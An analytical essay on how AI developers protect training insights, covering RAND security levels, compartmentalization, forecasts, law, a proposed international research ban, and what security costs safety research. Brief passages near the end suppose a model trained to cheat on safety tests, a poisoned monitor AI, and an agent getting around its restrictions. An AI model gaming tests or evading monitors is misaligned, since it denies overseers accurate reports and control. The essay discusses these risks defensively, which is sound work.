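| ISL3 | Ten criminals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices or USB drives, software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
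| ISL4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, limits on foreign travel | Changes how the company works |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Shielded buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work | Security comes before research |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, which many AI companies probably follow already. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. At level 4, researchers would have to report certain relationships, clear their social media posts with the company and pass a check when they leave a secure area. At level 5, the company might require them to live on site.

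The top levels also take years to prepare. A company cannot quickly build shielded rooms, vet its staff or find separate suppliers for each part of its research, and it may need the government's help. Even then, success is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a level 4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it is designed for, but they say only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

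### Why a locked server is not enough

RAND's earlier study of model weights recommends keeping the weights on servers and off laptops from its second security level upwards. A developer can also limit how much data leaves its data centre. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 8,000 days, or about 22 years, to copy an eight-terabyte model, the size that AI 2027 projects for the end of 2026. Under the same limit, a ten-kilobyte description of a training method would take about a second to copy.

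The description of an insight might leak without passing through the network. Insights exist in code, chat messages, slides and the minds of the people who use them, and researchers need these insights to do their work. A company can keep fewer copies of each insight and share it with fewer people, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely may be impossible.

They therefore centre their framework on compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the part needed for its work. A thief who breaks into one compartment gets only what is in it, and few employees know enough to give everything away.

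For example, suppose 200 people know all of a company's secrets and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. (AI 2027 starts from about this rate, which it considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project.) The chance that there is at least one spy is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the company divides these people into ten groups of 20 that share no secrets with each other, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of them is a spy. But the chance that any particular group contains a spy is only about 10%, and each spy learns only their own group's secrets. The protection is weaker if a few secrets account for most of the value, because a spy may be in the group that has them.

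### One request at every level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartments with an invented company whose training team has developed a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the savings depend on the data.

- Without any protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.
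- At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can open the training team's files. A thief needs only one stolen password.
- At level 2, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary.
- At level 3, each compartment has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software flags the transfer.
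- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer restricts any document she bases on it.
- At level 5, Chen does not know who works on training. An administrator forwards her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the company delivers it by hand on a storage device.

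At level 2 and above, Chen gets an answer to her question but cannot notice anything in the recipe that she had not thought to ask about, so the company loses any improvement she might have suggested.

RAND's experts agreed that insights need elaborate compartmentalization, and largely agreed on the measures for security levels 1 and 2. But some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were worth the money, while most experts with an intelligence background considered them essential for protection against states.

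The measures that would reduce productivity the most were especially controversial. Supporters of strict security and those who stressed its drawbacks generally agreed that the danger was real and that the measures would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption. Only one of the experts was an AI researcher, so the group was probably better at judging how well a measure would stop a spy than how much research it would prevent.

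### The AI 2027 security forecast

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, published in April 2025, rates developers separately on how well they protect weights and secrets. To reach a given secrets level, a developer must have a 95% chance of preventing that level's attackers from stealing more than one kilobyte of the past month's ten most useful kilobytes of information. Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,700 words, so the limit is about 170 words. The forecast estimates that stealing secrets requires taking about a million times less data than stealing weights, but its own figures, one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion.

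For the leading American company, the forecast expected:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, staff leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The accompanying text puts secrets level 5 in 2028, not December 2027. Security improves quickly in 2027 because China steals the company's weights, the US government steps in, and AI systems take over so much research that few people still need access.

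The prediction for weights at the end of 2026 looks about right. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, though without giving a detailed assessment. It also notes that Anthropic limits how much data can leave its networks. AI 2027 described such limits as the main challenge in reaching weights level 3.

Nobody has published a similar rating for secrets, but lapses in 2026 suggest that protection was weak. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. RAND's definition of an insight includes the software that lets a model use tools, so at least part of this code probably qualifies as one. In April, a group of unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. A developer that exposes its own code by mistake would struggle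 to stop a determined criminal group, so these lapses are consistent with a secrets level of 2 or lower.

The forecast also predicted that China would remain about six months behind until early 2027, which is close to ChinaTalk's later estimate of six to seven months. But it predicted that China would begin merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, and there is no public sign of that. Outsiders cannot check how many staff have access or how many spies there are.

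The forecast's assumption that automation helps secrecy by reducing the number of people who need access already looks doubtful, because AI agents also need access to do the work. The OpenAI model that published PowerCool leaked a technique without any human spy. A company that replaced 1,800 researchers with agents might still have at least as many ways to lose its secrets.

AI 2027's own polls also make secrets level 5 by the end of 2027 look optimistic. Of 27 people polled at a security workshop in November 2024, 63% agreed that no company would achieve level 5 protection for weights without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. And 56% doubted that a whole AI project could reach level 5 within six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion. People who attend such workshops may be more pessimistic than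 other experts, but secrets should be harder to protect than weights.

### What developers have promised

The developers' public safety frameworks focus on weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's security standard as protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, lists theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident".

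Anthropic's current safety roadmap goes slightly further. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." This should also protect many insights, since the training systems contain the code. But the goal sets no separate standard for insights, and Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

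OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires extra security during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, a "Critical" level of capability. The essay describes the details as vague or missing. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its security recommendations on how dangerous a model is, and aims them at preventing the theft of weights.

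This emphasis makes sense if the main worry is that a thief will use a dangerous model straight away, but an insight can be valuable long before any such model exists. If a company discovered a much cheaper training method while its models were still well below the danger thresholds, these rules would not require extra protection for the method. The company would still have strong commercial reasons to protect it, but would have made no public promise that outsiders could hold it to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies list their proprietary algorithms and training data alongside their internal models, and consider whether each needs more security.

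### What the law reaches

American law punishes the theft of trade secrets, but much leakage is legal. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let every contractor read its training code might therefore weaken its case. The law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival may work out a technique by studying a product it obtained lawfully. It also lets engineers use their general skills at a new employer. California, where several leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

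A person who steals a trade secret can receive up to ten years in prison, or 15 for economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on that requirement. Prosecution is also slow. Ding was convicted more than three years after he began copying files, and many AI techniques lose their value in less time. The law can therefore deter a thief, but it seldom protects a secret once someone has taken it.

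Courts have little power over a foreign company that receives stolen secrets, but the US government can impose sanctions. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in 2022, lets the president sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The State Department's statement on Zhisuan uses the language of that act.

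Export controls can cover knowledge as well as goods. Under US rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A company can therefore usually take a training method outside the rules by publishing it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not the algorithms behind them. In May, it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule.

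To prevent developers from publishing dangerous insights, Congress would have to narrow these exemptions. That would also affect universities, where researchers often cannot know in advance whether a result will matter to frontier developers.

Distillation fits these laws poorly. A company sells its model's answers to customers, so the answers are not secret. A customer who trains a rival model on them may be breaking a contract, and one who uses false accounts may also be committing fraud. It is less clear that either has stolen a trade secret. If the US government decided that they had, it could try to impose sanctions like those it imposed on Zhisuan. Sanctions would make business harder for the accused company, but its models would keep the abilities they had already gained.

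### An international ban on some research

MIRI has proposed going much further by stopping people from discovering certain insights at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The coalition would also forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

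The researchers call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here, because better algorithms would force inspectors to watch ever smaller computer clusters, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could also overwhelm the inspection system. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed by 7.2×, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

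Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

This would still be difficult to enforce. The proposal allows people to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 such chips could perform 10²² calculations in about 18 days. A small group could therefore test many ideas without its chips attracting attention, so governments would have to look for the researchers instead. If 20,000 people had the necessary skills and 1% secretly carried on, there would be 200 to find. Their progress would be limited, since many techniques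 that look good in small tests fail in large ones. But the agreement is supposed to last for decades if necessary, and a few successes might undermine it.

Verification could also cause leaks, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspectors who check a company's training methods would learn something about them, and each government would have to trust foreign inspectors not to use what they saw.

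One objection is that the ban would restrict scientific freedom, because governments would forbid people to investigate an idea based on what others might later build with it. Regulators would have to judge work before anyone knew its consequences. They might also stop useful safety research, since a better way to understand a model can help improve it. Scientists might avoid permitted subjects close to the banned ones for fear of breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars. They expect little harm to other sciences but accept that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI.

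Restrictions on nuclear research have been cited as a precedent for protecting AI insights, but they also show how hard it is to suppress an idea. In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. Nuclear weapons still remained difficult to build because governments could control uranium and plutonium. Controlling chips might similarly make dangerous AI systems difficult to build, but only while those systems need large numbers of chips.

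Governments could also target political opponents using the lists of researchers and the powers to inspect them. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would pose a greater danger of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control it. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect and a ban would prevent it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency.

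### The cost to safety research

Strict security makes it harder to give many people access to a developer's strongest models, and much current safety research needs that access. Researchers try to make a model deceive them, test whether a weaker AI can supervise it, or look for ways past its safeguards. Results from an older model may not apply to the newest one, because the newest one may be better at hiding what it is doing.

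Security would slow this work in several ways. Researchers might have to wait for approval before using a new tool or running an experiment. If an experiment takes two days and approval takes three more, then in 60 days someone who runs experiments one after another completes 12 instead of 30. Interpretability researchers may want to export large amounts of data about a model's internal activity, but security staff might forbid this because the data could reveal the weights. A developer that does not fully trust its latest model may also stop researchers from using it to speed up their work.

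Dividing research into compartments can also keep safety teams from connecting their findings. Suppose one team finds that a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, and another finds that a recent training method rewards the model for guessing what graders want. Together they might realize that the training method had taught the model to cheat on safety tests. If the teams cannot discuss their work, each may treat its finding as a minor oddity.

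Strict security would slow capability research as well as safety research, which could leave more time for safety. But it might slow safety research more, because safety researchers often need to study the behaviour of the largest models, while capability researchers can test many ideas on small ones. If it slowed both equally, there would be the same amount of safety work for each step in capability, spread over a longer time.

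Security can also use up the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and strict security slows its work by 20%, while a less secure rival continues at full speed. After a year, the leader has made 9.6 months of progress and the rival 12, so the lead has fallen to

6 + 9.6 − 12 = 3.6 months.

The security has delayed work by 2.4 months. By the earlier estimate, losing a year of insights to a close rival would reduce lead time by at most about 4.9 months. The security therefore preserves lead time only if it lowers the chance of such a loss by at least 49 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.49). If it slowed work by 5%, the required reduction would be 12 percentage points. If every leading developer had to meet the same standard, security would not put any of them behind the others.

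The 20% is only an illustration, but Anthropic has begun to measure how much isolated networks would reduce productivity. In May 2026, after early discussions, the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototype environments to test the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It did not publish a figure for the loss, and it had not focused on the physical security that would accompany isolation.

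A developer's security can be useful even if it cannot stop the most capable states. If only two or three governments can steal the developer's methods, fewer people will get them than if any criminal group can, and those governments will probably want to keep the methods from their own enemies.

Secrecy alone would not keep an AI system under control. Developers train their systems on large amounts of outside data, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it. For example, the attacker might corrupt the AI that monitors a more powerful model for signs of deception. Such an attack could contribute to a loss of control even if no secrets leaked.

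### Ways to reduce the cost

A developer could let many safety researchers use its strongest model inside a secure building while giving only a few people the training recipe. The researchers could test the model's behaviour, including whether it lies, without seeing the training code. But to find out why it had learned to lie, they would need to examine the training process, and a summary might leave out the detail that explains the problem. METR's staff ran into a similar difficulty when they could ask companies only about dangers they already suspected.

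*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies start with internal models that are riskier than their best public model. They would protect these at least well enough to stop the attackers in RAND's fourth class, and would disrupt fewer people by not imposing the same rules on everyone else. Safety researchers might still bear much of the burden, because they use models without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and the stricter rules would cover both. The essay also urges companies to ask their staff how stricter rules would affect their work, which could reveal such problems before the rules take effect.

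Outside researchers could pass a security check and work inside the developer's secure facilities. They could study the strongest models without taking copies away, and the developer would not have to publish its methods. But government vetting can take many months. At RAND's security level 5, only people cleared by a single country could see the most sensitive insights, which would exclude many of the world's AI researchers. Developers might also avoid their harshest critics if they chose the researchers.

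Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for longer but remain independent of it. Anthropic has committed to having them and to proposing, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support their access, funding and independence. They could follow a problem from one team to another, which is especially useful in a company with strict compartments. But under RAND's level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other, so evaluators could not follow a problem into or out of those compartments.

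A company could make an exception for a small evaluation team and watch it closely. At the 0.5% rate used earlier, the chance that at least one of ten evaluators is a spy would be about 5%. That is much lower than the 63% for 200 employees, but each evaluator would know far more than an employee confined to one compartment.

Some security measures would help safety directly. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The records could expose both an employee copying training code and an AI agent getting around its restrictions. They would also contain a detailed account of how Anthropic builds its models, so the company would have to guard them as carefully as any insight.
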